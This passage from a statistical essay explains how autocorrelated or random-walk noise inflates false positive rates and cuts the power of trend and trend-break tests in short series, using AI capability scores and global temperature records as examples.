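The reported standard error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while the true standard error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The ratio of true to reported error therefore grows with the square root of the sample size, and so does the typical t statistic. For ten releases, an exact calculation gives a ratio of 3.6 and a false positive rate of 55%. The false positive rate rises to about 70% for twenty releases, 82% for fifty and 88% for a hundred.

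As with the invented series, the regression goes wrong here because it treats late scores as independent evidence, even though they share the same earlier random shocks.

Granger and Newbold made this problem famous by generating two unrelated random walks of 50 steps, regressing one on the other, and repeating this 100 times. The ordinary t test was significant at the 5% level in 76 runs. The absolute value of the t statistic averaged 4.5, when it should have averaged about 0.8. They concluded that the standard error was too small by a factor of 5.6, so significance would require a t value of 11.2 instead of 2. For a random walk regressed on time, the formula above gives a larger factor, about 8.7 for 50 observations.

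Granger and Newbold also tried a case closer to a capability series, which combines lasting progress with measurement error. They added independent noise to each random walk, with the same variance as the walk's shocks, and the test still found a relationship in 64 of 100 runs. The share of significant regressions rose with more explanatory variables, reaching 96% with five unrelated random walks. When they used the step-to-step changes of the pure walks instead of their levels, the share fell to between 2% and 10%, about what one would expect from 100 runs of a sound test.

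In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang (1983) studied the case that matters for forecasters, a random walk regressed on the date. Although their walks had no drift, a straight line achieved an $R^2$ of around 0.44 regardless of the length of the series, and the residuals had only about 14% as much variation as the original walk. The fitting also created apparent cycles in the residuals, and an analyst could easily start looking for the causes of each upswing. The Cochrane–Orcutt correction, a standard adjustment for AR(1) noise, removed only part of the bias towards finding a trend.

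Durlauf and Phillips (1986), in *Trends Versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, followed the simulations with theorems on how least-squares estimates and tests behave in large samples when an analyst fits a time trend to a random walk (*Econometrica* published the paper in 1988). In *Challenges of Trending Time Series Econometrics*, Phillips restates the result that the probability of the fitted trend being statistically significant approaches one as the sample grows. Standard errors that allow for autocorrelation don't prevent this. He adds that if the data have some trend, almost any trend function will pass a significance test in a large enough sample, even if the function has the wrong form.

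The fitted slope is still a good estimate of the pace when the noise is a random walk. The best estimate is the average step, which has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and the variance of the regression slope is only a fifth larger, a result Canjels and Watson credit to Durlauf and Phillips. In the invented series of ten releases, the two estimates are almost identical, at 2.89 and 2.90 points per quarter, but the regression gives a standard error of 0.27 and the scatter of the nine steps gives 0.77. With the larger standard error, the trend is still significant, with a t statistic of 3.7 instead of 10.6. This is one reason not to worry that AI progress itself is an artefact of persistent noise. Claims about the exact pace are much less secure. An older pace of 2 points per quarter would be 3.3 standard errors from the fitted slope using the regression's standard error, but only about 1.2 using the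 one from the steps.

In a short series, strong AR(1) noise and a random walk distort the false positive rate of a trend test to a similar degree. The distortion depends roughly on the product $n(1-\rho)$, which measures the length of the series relative to how long departures from the trend last. Elliott (2020), in *Testing for a trend with persistent errors*, simulated 10,000 series of 500 observations each and plotted the false positive rates of standard trend tests against this product. The tests, which included the previous score as a predictor or corrected for an estimated $\rho$, kept to their nominal rate when the product was large, but not when it was close to zero. Ten releases with $\rho=0.8$ give a product of 2, the same as 500 observations with $\rho=0.996$. Even if shocks to AI progress eventually fade, a series may therefore behave much like a random walk over the few years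 on record.

### Bends that look like trend breaks

An acceleration test requires more of the data than a slope test because it has to distinguish two slopes in the same series. When noise is persistent, a short run of chance steps, such as the 7 and 6 in the invented series, can be mistaken for a change in slope.

Stock and Watson (1988), in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, illustrate this with American economic output. They fitted one straight trend to output per person in the 1950s and another to the 1960s, and extended both to 1987. The two forecasts were far from each other and from the actual figure, and the bands around them, meant to cover about 95% of outcomes, were unreliable. Anyone who compared the two decades with an ordinary regression would have concluded that growth accelerated around 1960. Stock and Watson model the trend in output as a random walk with drift, and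 under that model the 1960s need no special explanation. They concede that a finite record cannot establish with certainty that a series has lasting shocks.

For the broken-line test on ten quarterly releases, with a break the forecaster fixes in advance at quarter 5, the false positive rate is about 18% if $\rho=0.5$ and 28% if $\rho=0.8$. Under a random walk it is 32%. These rates are lower than those for the slope test because slow noise resembles a straight line more than a bend, so the fitted line absorbs much of it. Half of the false alarms are slowdowns, so a forecaster who uses the two-sided cut-off but only announces accelerations would raise false alarms half as often, or 16% of the time under a random walk.

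The advantage over the slope test shrinks as the series grows. With a break halfway through a long random walk, the true standard error is about $\sqrt{0.6\,n}$ times the reported one. The false positive rate reaches about a half by 20 releases and four in five by 100. A single bend in the middle of a random walk removes on average three-eighths of the squared residuals that a straight line leaves. If the noise were independent, the bend would remove only $1/(n-2)$ of them, or about 1% for 100 observations. An F test compares the actual reduction with the one expected under independent noise, so the bend almost always tests as significant.

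A random walk would produce a t statistic as extreme as the invented series' 4.35 about 9% of the time, against 0.3% for independent noise. (The comparison of average steps uses a different statistic, which is why it gave 22% for the same scores.)

These figures assume that the forecaster chose the break date before seeing the data. Using the data to choose it raises the rates further. *Spurious Break* (Nunes, Kuan and Newbold, 1995) studied the usual estimate, which is the date at which a break improves the fit most. This estimate approaches the true relative position of a break as the series grows, provided the noise is not a random walk or something like it. With noise that does accumulate, the method can find a break when there is none, and the false break tends to fall near the middle of the series. *A Note on Spurious Break* (Bai, 1998) proved this tendency mathematically.

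A break date in the middle of a series is therefore weak evidence by itself. Forecasters usually support one by pointing to an event around that time, but AI has enough notable releases in any half-year to explain almost any date. An outside event is better evidence if the forecaster named it in advance, but persistent noise still produces the false positive rates above.

Switching from significance tests to model selection doesn't solve the problem. The Schwarz criterion scores each model by its fit, with a penalty for every extra parameter:

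$$n\log\frac{\text{SSR}}{n}+p\log n$$

where SSR is the sum of squared residuals and $p$ the number of fitted parameters. Lower scores are better. For the ten invented releases, the straight line scores 20.5. The broken line scores 9.8, or 12.1 if its break date counts as a fourth parameter, so the criterion clearly prefers the bend. But if the forecaster applies it to the nine steps, which is the right comparison for a random walk, a constant average step scores 16.2 and a change of average scores 16.4. The preference for a break has vanished. Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996), in *Spurious number of breaks*, proved a general version of this: applied to a series with lasting shocks and no breaks, the criterion finds too many of them. They regard it as a fair stand-in for what people conclude from looking at a graph, so the eye presumably makes the same mistake.

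Durlauf and Phillips found that F tests discriminate poorly between a trend and a random walk but that the Durbin–Watson statistic, which a forecaster can calculate from the residuals, is informative. It is the sum of squared changes between neighbouring residuals divided by the sum of squared residuals. It is near 2 if neighbouring residuals are uncorrelated and falls towards zero as they become more alike. It averaged 0.32 in Granger and Newbold's regressions of one random walk on another.

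The statistic is 0.87 for the straight line through the invented series, which suggests that the noise carries over from one quarter to the next. But a real bend also lowers the statistic, because a straight line through a bent series leaves runs of positive, then negative, then positive residuals. When the forecaster adds the break in quarter 5, the statistic rises to 2.63 and no longer suggests persistence. From a low value, the forecaster can therefore conclude that a straight line with independent noise is the wrong model, but not whether the line or the noise assumption is at fault. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, warn that break tests can have distorted error rates even after a correction for autocorrelation, especially when the noise is strongly persistent. Econometricians have designed trend-break tests that keep their intended false positive rate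 under both kinds of noise, but mostly for far longer series.

Assuming a random walk when the noise is really independent leads to errors in the other direction. The steps look very noisy, so their standard error comes out too big and the test misses many real changes. With ten releases, the comparison of average steps before and after quarter 5 would falsely report a change less than 1% of the time. Elliott found the same pattern in trend tests that assume a random walk, whose false positive rate fell quickly towards zero when the noise faded instead of accumulating.

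### Noise that fades very slowly

Some series lie between AR(1) noise and a random walk. In long-memory noise, the correlation between two departures falls as a power of the gap between them, roughly as $k^{2d-1}$, whereas AR(1) correlations fall exponentially. The parameter $d$ is zero for noise without long memory and 1 for a random walk; below one half, departures eventually fade. For $d$ between zero and one half, the correlations fall so slowly that their sum grows without limit. The variance inflation factor therefore grows as $n^{2d}$ and the typical t statistic as $n^d$. With $d=0.3$, a series ten times as long has t statistics about twice as large, and the false positive rate rises from about 14% for ten releases towards 100% as the series grows. Phillips estimated $d$ for nearly three centuries of British prices and bond yields and mostly found values between 0.75 and 1. Long memory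 is conceivable in AI progress too, because a mixture of advantages that fade at many different speeds can produce it. For example, the advantage from a training trick may last months and that from a larger computing budget several years. No capability series is nearly long enough to estimate $d$.

### The rates side by side

The rates below are for two-sided tests at the nominal 5% level on equally spaced releases. The change-of-slope test uses a break at quarter 5, which the forecaster chose in advance.

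| Noise model | Slope test, 10 releases | Change-of-slope test, 10 releases | As the series grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 5% | Both stay at 5% |
| AR(1), $\rho=0.5$ | 21% | 18% | Both level off at 26% |
| AR(1), $\rho=0.8$ | 40% | 28% | Both level off at 51% |
| Long memory, $d=0.3$ | 14% | 10% | Both rise slowly towards 100% |
| Random walk with drift | 55% | 32% | Both rise towards 100%; at 100 releases, 88% and about 80% |

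## How series length limits what a test can detect

A test with the right false positive rate can still miss a real change, and often will if the series is short. A longer series raises the test's power, but "longer" can mean more releases or more years, and how much each raises power depends on the noise model.

### More releases or more years

For $n$ releases at equal intervals $\Delta$, the sum of squared distances from the middle date is $\Delta^2n(n^2-1)/12$. If the noise is independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the fitted slope is therefore

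$$\text{Var}(\hat b)=\frac{12\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2\,n(n^2-1)}\approx\frac{12\,\sigma^2}{n\,T^2}$$

where $T=n\Delta$ is the number of years the series covers. Doubling the number of releases within the same years halves this variance. Doubling the years at the same release rate doubles both $n$ and $T$, which divides the variance by eight. The extra years help so much because an error of two points tilts a long line less than a short one.

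Under a random walk with drift, the best estimate of the pace is the average step, and adding up the steps cancels every score except the first and the last:

$$\hat b=\frac{y_{\text{last}}-y_{\text{first}}}{T},\qquad \text{Var}(\hat b)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{yr}}^2}{T}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{yr}}^2$ is the variance of the shocks that accumulate in a year, and $T$ is the time from the first release to the last. The number of releases does not appear in the formula. Extra releases in the same period improve the estimate of the size of the shocks, but not the estimate of the underlying pace. Similarly, hourly share prices give no better estimate of the average yearly return than the prices at the start and end of the record. If every training run added its own shock of a fixed size, extra releases would make the estimate of the pace less certain.

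AR(1) noise that fades with calendar time lies between these two cases. In a long series, the inflation factor $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ grows as releases get closer together, which cancels most of the benefit of having more of them. However frequent the releases, the variance cannot fall below about

$$\frac{24\,\tau\,\sigma^2}{T^3}$$

where $\tau$ again sets how long a departure lasts. Independent releases spaced $2\tau$ apart would give the same variance. If departures have a correlation of 0.6 over three months, $2\tau$ is about a year, so even monthly releases determine the slope no better than one independent release a year would. Going from annual to quarterly releases cuts the variance by 23%, where independent noise would give a cut of 75%. Going from quarterly to monthly releases cuts it by a further 2%.

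The variance still falls in proportion to $1/T^3$, but only once the series is much longer than $\tau$. Until then, the noise has had little time to fade, so adding years reduces the variance about as slowly as it does under a random walk.

| Noise model | Twice the releases, same years | Twice the years, same release rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Standard error falls 29% | Standard error falls 65% |
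| AR(1), long series, frequent releases | Hardly falls | Falls 65% |
| Random walk with drift | Does not fall | Falls 29% |

### The shorter side of the break

To test for a change of pace, a forecaster can fit a separate line to each side of the break date and compare the slopes. With independent noise the errors of the two slopes are unrelated, so their variances add:

$$\text{SE}(\hat b_2-\hat b_1)=\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n_1(n_1^2-1)}+\frac{12}{n_2(n_2^2-1)}}$$

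Each term shrinks roughly with the cube of the number of releases in its segment, so the shorter segment contributes most of the uncertainty.

Suppose an index rises 8 points a year and then 15.5, which is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. Releases are quarterly, $\sigma$ is 2 points, and the forecaster has eight releases before the break and four after it. The estimated slope has a variance of 1.5 before the break and 12.8 after it, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{14.3}$, or 3.8 points a year. The true change of 7.5 is 1.98 standard errors, just above the 5% cut-off of 1.96. Estimates scatter evenly around the true change, so slightly more than half of them exceed the cut-off, and the test detects the change 51% of the time.

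Even an infinitely long record before the break would raise the test's power to only 55%, whereas two more quarterly releases after the break would raise it to 91%. A trend is much easier to detect than a break in one, and five quarterly releases are enough to distinguish a pace of 8 points a year from zero 89% of the time.

These figures apply when the forecaster knows $\sigma$. Estimating it from the twelve scores raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.31 and lowers the power from 51% to 41%.

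The next table repeats the calculation with more data after the break and with other noise models. Every case has eight quarterly releases before the break. In the AR(1) column, the total $\sigma$ is still 2 points, and half of each departure from the trend carries over to the next quarter. In the random-walk column, the lasting shocks have a standard deviation of 2 points per quarter. Every test uses the correct standard error for its noise model, so the false positive rate is always 5%. The numbers in brackets are the slope ratios that the test would detect 80% of the time.

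| After the break | Independent | AR(1), $\rho=0.5$ per quarter | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 releases in one year | 51% (2.3) | 44% (2.5) | 32% (2.8) |
| 8 releases in one year | 78% (2.0) | 47% (2.4) | 32% (2.8) |
| 8 releases in two years | 99% (1.6) | 86% (1.9) | 44% (2.4) |

With four releases after the break, carry-over reduces power only slightly, because in so short a segment it affects the level more than the slope. It has a larger effect on how much power is gained from more frequent releases. Doubling the number of releases within the year adds 27 percentage points of power if the noise is independent, but only 3 if $\rho$ is 0.5.

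With a second year of data, the test is almost certain to detect the change under independent noise but is still weak under a random walk. Under a random walk, its power can never exceed 70%, even if the series runs for decades after the break, because the pace before the break is estimated from only seven steps. An 80% chance of detecting the change would take about four and a half years of data on each side of the break.

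A collection of short series might show which column applies, even though a single one can't. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies, often with only 15 or 20 observations each. Most of these series were much too short to test whether shocks last, so they assumed that every technology follows the same kind of process, made forecasts from past data and pooled the errors. A random walk with drift gave more accurate forecasts on average than a fixed trend with independent noise, especially over short horizons. This is a reason to take the random-walk column seriously, though the evidence comes from costs rather than capability scores.

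A forecaster can gain power by assuming that the two lines meet at the break, as the broken-line test on the invented series did. With four releases after the break and independent noise, assuming that the lines meet at the eighth release raises the power from 51% to 73%. But if progress came as a jump, this assumption can make it look like a faster pace. If a series had a constant pace and a one-off gain of 5 points at the ninth release, the joined lines would on average show an increase in pace of 4.3 points a year. Global temperature is unlikely to jump for physical reasons, but capability scores have no such constraint, as the possible jump at Claude Mythos illustrates.

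### Why significant changes look too large

In the example with four later releases, an estimated change has to exceed 7.4 points a year to be significant, whatever the true change is. A forecaster who reports only significant results therefore reports roughly the upper half of the possible estimates. If the true change is $\delta$ and the standard error is SE, the average significant increase is

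$$\delta+\text{SE}\cdot\frac{\varphi(1.96-\delta/\text{SE})}{\Phi(\delta/\text{SE}-1.96)}$$

For the true change of 7.5 points a year, this comes to 10.5, 40% too large. The overestimate comes from the same kind of selection that gives record-setting models a positive average error.

Smaller changes are harder to detect, and their significant estimates are more exaggerated. If the pace rose by 3 points a year, the test would detect it 12% of the time, and the average significant increase would be 9.3, about three times the true change. About one in forty significant results would point to a slowdown. Under a random walk, an estimate has to reach 9.8 to be significant, and a true change of 7.5 produces an average significant increase of 13.1. With eight releases over two years and independent noise, nearly every estimate is significant and the exaggeration is below 1%.

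So when a short series appears to show a dramatic acceleration, the true acceleration may well be modest. The confidence interval gives a fairer picture than the estimate alone. In the four-release example, an estimated increase in pace of 7.5 points a year is only just significant, and its interval runs from 0.1 to 14.9. If the earlier pace was 8 points a year, that range includes both a negligible change and a near-tripling.

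Hausfather (2026), in *How not to detect warming acceleration*, simulated 5,000 temperature records that each warm by a steady 0.20°C per decade from 1971 to 2025, with noise like that of the real record. He then applied a procedure from a recent paper by Jin and Pu, which fits separate lines before and after the split year that gives the largest contrast. The procedure found a significant acceleration in 22% to 34% of the records, partly because it did not correct for searching over split years. In one of these records, the estimated warming rate rose from 0.19 to 0.36°C per decade. The test was unlikely to flag a small change in such a record, so its false alarms look like large accelerations.

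### How long climate researchers have had to wait

Environmental scientists worked out the required length of a series decades ago, because they had to decide how long to run their monitoring stations. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, considered monthly data, for which the slope formula with independent noise reduces to a variance of about $\sigma^2/T^3$. Allowing for AR(1) noise and solving for $T$ gives the number of years needed to detect a trend of $b$ per year:

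$$T^*=\left[\frac{3.3\,\sigma}{|b|}\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}\right]^{2/3}$$

The 3.3 in the formula is the sum of 2, the cut-off in standard errors, and 1.3, which raises the power to 90%. If monthly values vary by 10% around a trend of 5% per decade, detecting the trend takes 16 years with independent noise, 23 years with $\rho=0.5$ and 33 years with $\rho=0.8$. For 14 American stations that measured ultraviolet radiation, the formula gave 15 to 24 years for a trend of that size.

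The formula needs a value for $\rho$, which is much harder to estimate than $\sigma$. For ozone measurements at Tateno in Japan, the estimated wait was about 14 years. When $\rho$ was estimated from two years of monthly data, the 95% interval for that wait was 9 to 20 years; with five years of data, it was 11 to 17. A forecaster with ten model releases would estimate $\rho$ even less precisely.

Weatherhead and colleagues also calculated the effect of replacing an instrument partway through a record. If the replacement shifts all later readings by an unknown amount, the analysis has to estimate the shift along with the trend. A shift halfway through doubles the standard error of the trend and adds roughly 50% to the years needed to detect it. Ignoring the shift can be worse, because it can produce a false trend. At Albuquerque, ultraviolet radiation seemed to fall by 0.85% a year, four times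 the standard error. Once the model allowed for a shift in September 1986, the estimate became a rise of 0.10% a year with a standard error of 0.32. Running the old and new instruments side by side for a while avoids most of the added uncertainty. METR's horizons for the same models on its old and new task suites serve a similar purpose.

Detecting a change in a trend's rate takes even longer. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues tested four records of global temperature up to 2023 and detected no change in the warming rate after the 1970s (*A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, 2024). In HadCRUT, a British record, the largest change in the fitted rate since 1970 was at 2012, when it rose from 0.019 to 0.029°C a year. This 53% increase was only 1.5 standard errors. Significance would have required about 2.0 standard errors if the break date had been fixed in advance, but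 searching over dates raised the threshold to 3.1. To reach that threshold, the fitted rate would have had to increase by 107%.

They repeated this calculation for other start dates and for data that will not exist for years. These are the smallest significant increases for HadCRUT:

| Start of the surge | Data to 2024 | Data to 2030 | Data to 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 67% | 61% | 55% |
| 2010 | 84% | 58% | 39% |
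| 2015 | 133% | – | – |

If a surge began in 2015, the nine years of data after the break leave the later slope so uncertain that the test could detect the surge only if the rate had more than doubled. For a surge that began in 2010, sixteen more years of data would cut the detection threshold by more than half. The same sixteen years would lower the threshold much less for a surge that began in 1990, because the shorter segment is then the one before the break, from 1970 to 1990, and new data cannot lengthen it.

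Beaulieu and colleagues use "detectable" in a weaker sense than the 1998 formula does. They solved for the estimate that would just reach significance, but a true change of that size would reach significance only about half the time. For a power of 80%, the warming rate after 2012 would have had to increase by roughly 135% instead of 107%. They also chose not to use a one-sided test, which has more power, because if the data have already suggested an increase, testing the same data only for an increase overstates its significance. In the invented index with four later releases, a one-sided test would raise the power from 51% to 63%.

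Climate researchers need decades of data mainly because the noise is large compared with a year's warming. HadCRUT's yearly values scatter around the trend by about 0.10°C, which equals five years of warming. In the invented index, the noise of 2 points equals only three months of progress at the earlier pace. If departures from the AI trend are about that small and fade quickly, forecasters may be able to detect a doubling of the pace within a year or two.

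### Less noise instead of more years

The slope's standard error is proportional to $\sigma/T^{1.5}$ at a fixed release rate, so halving the noise has the same effect as making the series 1.6 times as long. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), Foster and Rahmstorf first repeated the 2024 test with one more year of data, and the result was still not significant. They then reduced the noise by estimating the effects of El Niño (a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific), volcanic eruptions and variations in sunlight, and subtracting them from the temperature record. In the adjusted data, the same test found a change in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence in all five datasets. Without the exceptionally hot years 2023 and 2024, the result was still significant in two of the five.

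Foster told Carbon Brief, in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says*, that researchers had agreed the rate of warming was higher but "we couldn't prove that statistically". The negative result in 2024 was therefore compatible with a real acceleration, as the researchers who reported it said at the time.

However, the adjustment is an estimate, and Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, objects that the significance tests ignore its uncertainty and that some natural variability remains in the adjusted series. Lenssen also compared warming over 2000–2012 and 2013–2025 in climate model simulations. The average rate rose from 0.18 to 0.30°C per decade, but the two sets of simulated trends overlapped, so a real acceleration of this size would be hard to detect by comparing 13-year trends.

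Pasini (2026), in *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series*, raised a separate concern that the original analysis mishandled autocorrelation and might have found spurious breaks. Pasini retested the adjusted series with a correction for autocorrelation and still found a break around 2013–2014, after which the rate of warming doubled. This addresses the concern about autocorrelation but not Lenssen's, since Pasini took the adjusted data as given. Hausfather's calculation better addresses Lenssen's concern. On unadjusted data to 2025, averaged over six datasets, the demanding test of 2024 gives a p-value of 0.06. When the natural influences and the trend are estimated in the same statistical model, the p-value falls below 0.001. Estimating them together means the test accounts for uncertainty about the size of each influence, but it doesn't correct the error if the model describes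 El Niño's effect wrongly.

The date at which a change becomes detectable also depends on the dataset and the test. In *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, Vera-Valdés (2026) tested five global mean temperature datasets for a gradual upward curve instead of a break. He started with data from 1970 to 1990, extended the record month by month to 2025 and corrected for the hundreds of repeated tests. Acceleration first became detectable in mid-2023 in one dataset, late 2023 in another and mid-2024 in a third, and was still not detectable in the other two at the end of 2025. A single test on the full record, which needs no correction for repetition, found acceleration in all five. When he also let the data determine the shape of the curve, the test detected acceleration in fewer datasets, because estimating the shape used up some of the information in the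 data.

AI forecasters can reduce noise too, but mainly the part that comes from measurement. In the invented index, cutting $\sigma$ from 2 points to 1.4 would raise the power with four later releases from 51% to 81%, as long as the noise is independent. A benchmark developer could do this by adding tasks if most of the scatter came from luck with tasks. If the scatter reflects real differences between models, more tasks will only measure those differences more precisely. Subtracting the effect of training compute, as climate researchers subtract the effect of El Niño, would change the question, because growth in compute helps drive the trend, while El Niño comes and goes.

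## Tests that correct for autocorrelation, and how they do in short series

The power figures above assume that the forecaster knows how much noise carries over from one release to the next, but the forecaster has to estimate this from the same few scores. Economists, hydrologists and ecologists have devised many corrections for this autocorrelation, and most of them work well in series of several hundred observations. In a series of ten or twenty releases, most of them correct too little because the estimate of the autocorrelation is too low.

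### Why the estimated carry-over is too low

The usual estimate of $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring residuals:

$$\hat\rho=\frac{\sum e_i\,e_{i+1}}{\sum e_i^2}$$

For the straight line through the invented series of ten scores, it is 0.47.

A fitted line follows slow noise and so removes some of the evidence of persistence. Van Giersbergen (2004), in *On the Effect of Deterministic Terms on the Bias*, derived the approximate size of the error when the forecaster fits an intercept and a trend:

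$$E[\hat\rho]-\rho\approx-\frac{2\rho}{n}-\frac{2(1+\rho)}{n}=-\frac{2+4\rho}{n}$$

The $2\rho/n$ would be there even if the forecaster knew the trend exactly. The rest comes from fitting the line, and it is twice as large as it would be with an intercept alone. With 12 releases, a true $\rho$ of 0.5 gives an average estimate of about 0.17. Individual estimates scatter around that average by roughly 0.25, so many series with substantial carry-over show none at all. (The approximation gets worse as $\rho$ approaches 1.)

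Testing for an acceleration makes the bias in the estimate of $\rho$ larger. Van Giersbergen notes that adding a quadratic term raises the part of the bias due to fitting the trend from $2(1+\rho)/n$ to $3(1+\rho)/n$. A bend in the middle of the series should have a similar effect. In a series of ten points, a true $\rho$ of 0.5 would then be estimated as −0.05 on average. In the invented series, the estimate falls from 0.47 with a straight line to −0.34 with a broken line.

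Running the formula backwards corrects the estimate of $\rho$. For the straight line, $(0.47+2/10)/(1-4/10)$ gives a corrected $\rho$ of 1.1, which is impossible for noise that fades and suggests a random walk. But the correction also magnifies the scatter. Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, used millions of simulated series to derive a better correction for the simpler case without a trend. With 15 observations, their correction moves any estimate above 0.5 to nearly 1. It removes almost all of the average bias, but the typical error in $\rho$ rises slightly, from 0.26 to 0.29. With 30 observations, the typical error is 0.17 with or without the correction.

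### Effective sample size

The simplest remedy treats $n$ correlated releases as a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_e=n\,\frac{1-\hat\rho}{1+\hat\rho}$$

This is the same as multiplying the standard error by $\sqrt{(1+\hat\rho)/(1-\hat\rho)}$. The ten invented scores count as 3.6 independent scores, and the standard error of the slope rises from 0.27 to 0.45.

The next table gives the false positive rates when the forecaster puts the average biased estimate into this formula. The rates are approximate because the calculation leaves out the scatter of $\hat\rho$ around its average.

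| Releases | True $\rho$ | Average $\hat\rho$ | Standard error multiplied by | Multiplier needed | False positive rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 20% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 8% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 12% |

With ten releases and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the correction only lowers the false positive rate from 21% to 16%.

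When the test is for a change of slope, the correction can even raise the t statistic. The broken line fitted to the invented series has negatively autocorrelated residuals, so the formula shrinks the standard error of the change from 0.61 to 0.43 and raises the t statistic from 4.35 to 6.2. A careful forecaster would not use a negative $\hat\rho$, but would then be left with the uncorrected test.

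### Newey–West errors and fixed-bandwidth cut-offs

Newey–West standard errors don't assume AR(1) noise. They replace the variance of the residuals with an estimate of the long-run variance, which adds up the covariances of residuals one, two or more releases apart:

$$\hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{M-1}\Big(1-\frac{j}{M}\Big)\hat\gamma_j$$

Here $\hat\gamma_j$ is the average product of residuals $j$ releases apart, and the bandwidth $M$ sets how many of these terms the sum includes. With $M=3$, the weight is two thirds for $j=1$ and one third for $j=2$.

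No choice of $M$ works well for ten releases. A small $M$ leaves out real carry-over. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the true long-run variance is 3 times the ordinary variance, but $M=3$ would give only 1.8 times even if every covariance were estimated exactly. A large $M$ tends to make the estimate too small because least-squares residuals sum to zero. If every covariance had full weight, $\hat\omega^2$ would be exactly zero for any data. For the invented series, $M=3$ raises the slope's standard error only to 0.31.

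Kiefer and Vogelsang proposed changing the cut-off as well. The standard theory treats $\hat\omega^2$ as accurate. They instead held the ratio $b=M/n$ fixed and worked out how the t statistic behaves when $\hat\omega^2$ is both noisy and too small. Bunzel and Vogelsang (2003) applied this to trends in *Powerful Trend Function Tests That are Robust to Strong Serial Correlation*. With the weights they recommend, the cut-off for a one-sided 5% test rises from the usual 1.65 to 1.71 for $b=0.02$ and to 2.39 for $b=0.16$.

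These cut-offs are right in long series if the effect of each random shock fades over time. A random walk, whose shocks never fade, leads to a different distribution. Bunzel and Vogelsang give this as the reason that tests of this kind raise too many false alarms when noise is very persistent. *Further Results on Size and Power of Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Tests* (2017) proves that a large class of autocorrelation-corrected tests is unsatisfactory for trends even when shocks do fade. It also cites a 1995 ecological study by Bence, in which confidence intervals corrected for autocorrelation contained the true value much too seldom.

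### Prewhitening

Prewhitening removes the carry-over from the data before the test. The forecaster estimates $\rho$ and replaces each score with

$$y_i-\hat\rho\,y_{i-1}$$

If $\hat\rho$ is right, the noise in the new series is independent. The slope of the new series is $(1-\rho)$ times the original slope. The Cochrane–Orcutt method fits a line to the new series and scales the slope back up, but it loses the first score, which has no predecessor. In a series of ten scores with independent noise, dropping the first loses 27% of the information about the slope. Canjels and Watson found that Cochrane–Orcutt performs poorly for trends and preferred the Prais–Winsten method, which keeps the first score and rescales it. Both methods are forms of generalised least squares (GLS), which fits the line while allowing for correlated noise.

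Hardison, Perretti and colleagues (2019) tested GLS on series as short as most capability series in *A simulation study of trend detection methods for integrated ecosystem assessment*. For each of 10,000 simulated series, they fitted one line with independent noise and one with AR(1) noise, then kept the one that scored better on a model-selection criterion adjusted for small samples. When there was no trend and $\rho=0.9$, this method gave false positives in about half of the series of 10 observations and 26% of the series of 30. The false positive rate fell to 5% only beyond 650 observations. Even with independent noise, it was 9.3% at $n=10$.

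GLS had one advantage in this test because the true noise model was always among the options, but it still exaggerated the slopes it found significant. With a strong trend and $\rho=0.9$, the median significant slope in series of length 10 was 79% too steep.

### The Mann–Kendall test

The Mann–Kendall test uses only the order of the scores. It takes every pair of releases and subtracts the number of pairs in which the later score is lower from the number in which it is higher. If there is no trend and the scores are independent, the result $S$ averages zero and has variance

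$$\text{Var}(S)=\frac{n(n-1)(2n+5)}{18}$$

Ten releases make 45 pairs. The later release scores higher in every pair of the invented series, so $S$ is 45, which is 3.9 standard deviations above zero after a continuity correction.

That result is uninformative, because $S$ always takes its largest possible value in a series of frontier models. The test would report a significant trend in any such series of five or more models, even if every record was set by chance.

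It makes more sense to apply the test to the steps and check whether they tend to get larger. The nine invented steps give $S=10$, with a standard deviation of 9.1 and a p-value of about 0.3. Like the comparison of average steps, this provides little evidence of an acceleration.

Carry-over widens the distribution of $S$ just as it does that of a slope. Hamed and Rao's 1998 correction multiplies the variance by

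$$1+\frac{2}{n(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(n-k)(n-k-1)(n-k-2)\,r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the correlation between the ranks of detrended scores $k$ releases apart. The sum includes only correlations that are themselves statistically significant, to keep out noise. With ten releases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.62 to be significant at the 5% level. A true $\rho$ of 0.5 produces an average estimate of 0.1, so the correction would hardly ever switch on.

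Hydrologists have also combined Mann–Kendall with prewhitening, but removing the autocorrelation also removes part of the trend, as Burger notes in *On trend detection*. Trend-free prewhitening is meant to avoid this. It grew out of simulations like those of Yue, Pilon and colleagues (2002), in *The influence of autocorrelation on the ability to detect trend*, of series with both a trend and AR(1) noise. The forecaster estimates the slope, subtracts the trend, prewhitens what is left, adds the trend back and runs the test. But the estimated slope includes any drift the noise produced by chance. Adding the trend back restores this drift in full, while prewhitening has shrunk the noise around it. In Hardison and colleagues' simulations with $\rho=0.9$ and 30 observations, the method had a false positive rate of about 35%, compared with about 59% for the plain Mann–Kendall test. Going from 10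 observations to 30 hardly helped trend-free prewhitening.

### Bootstraps

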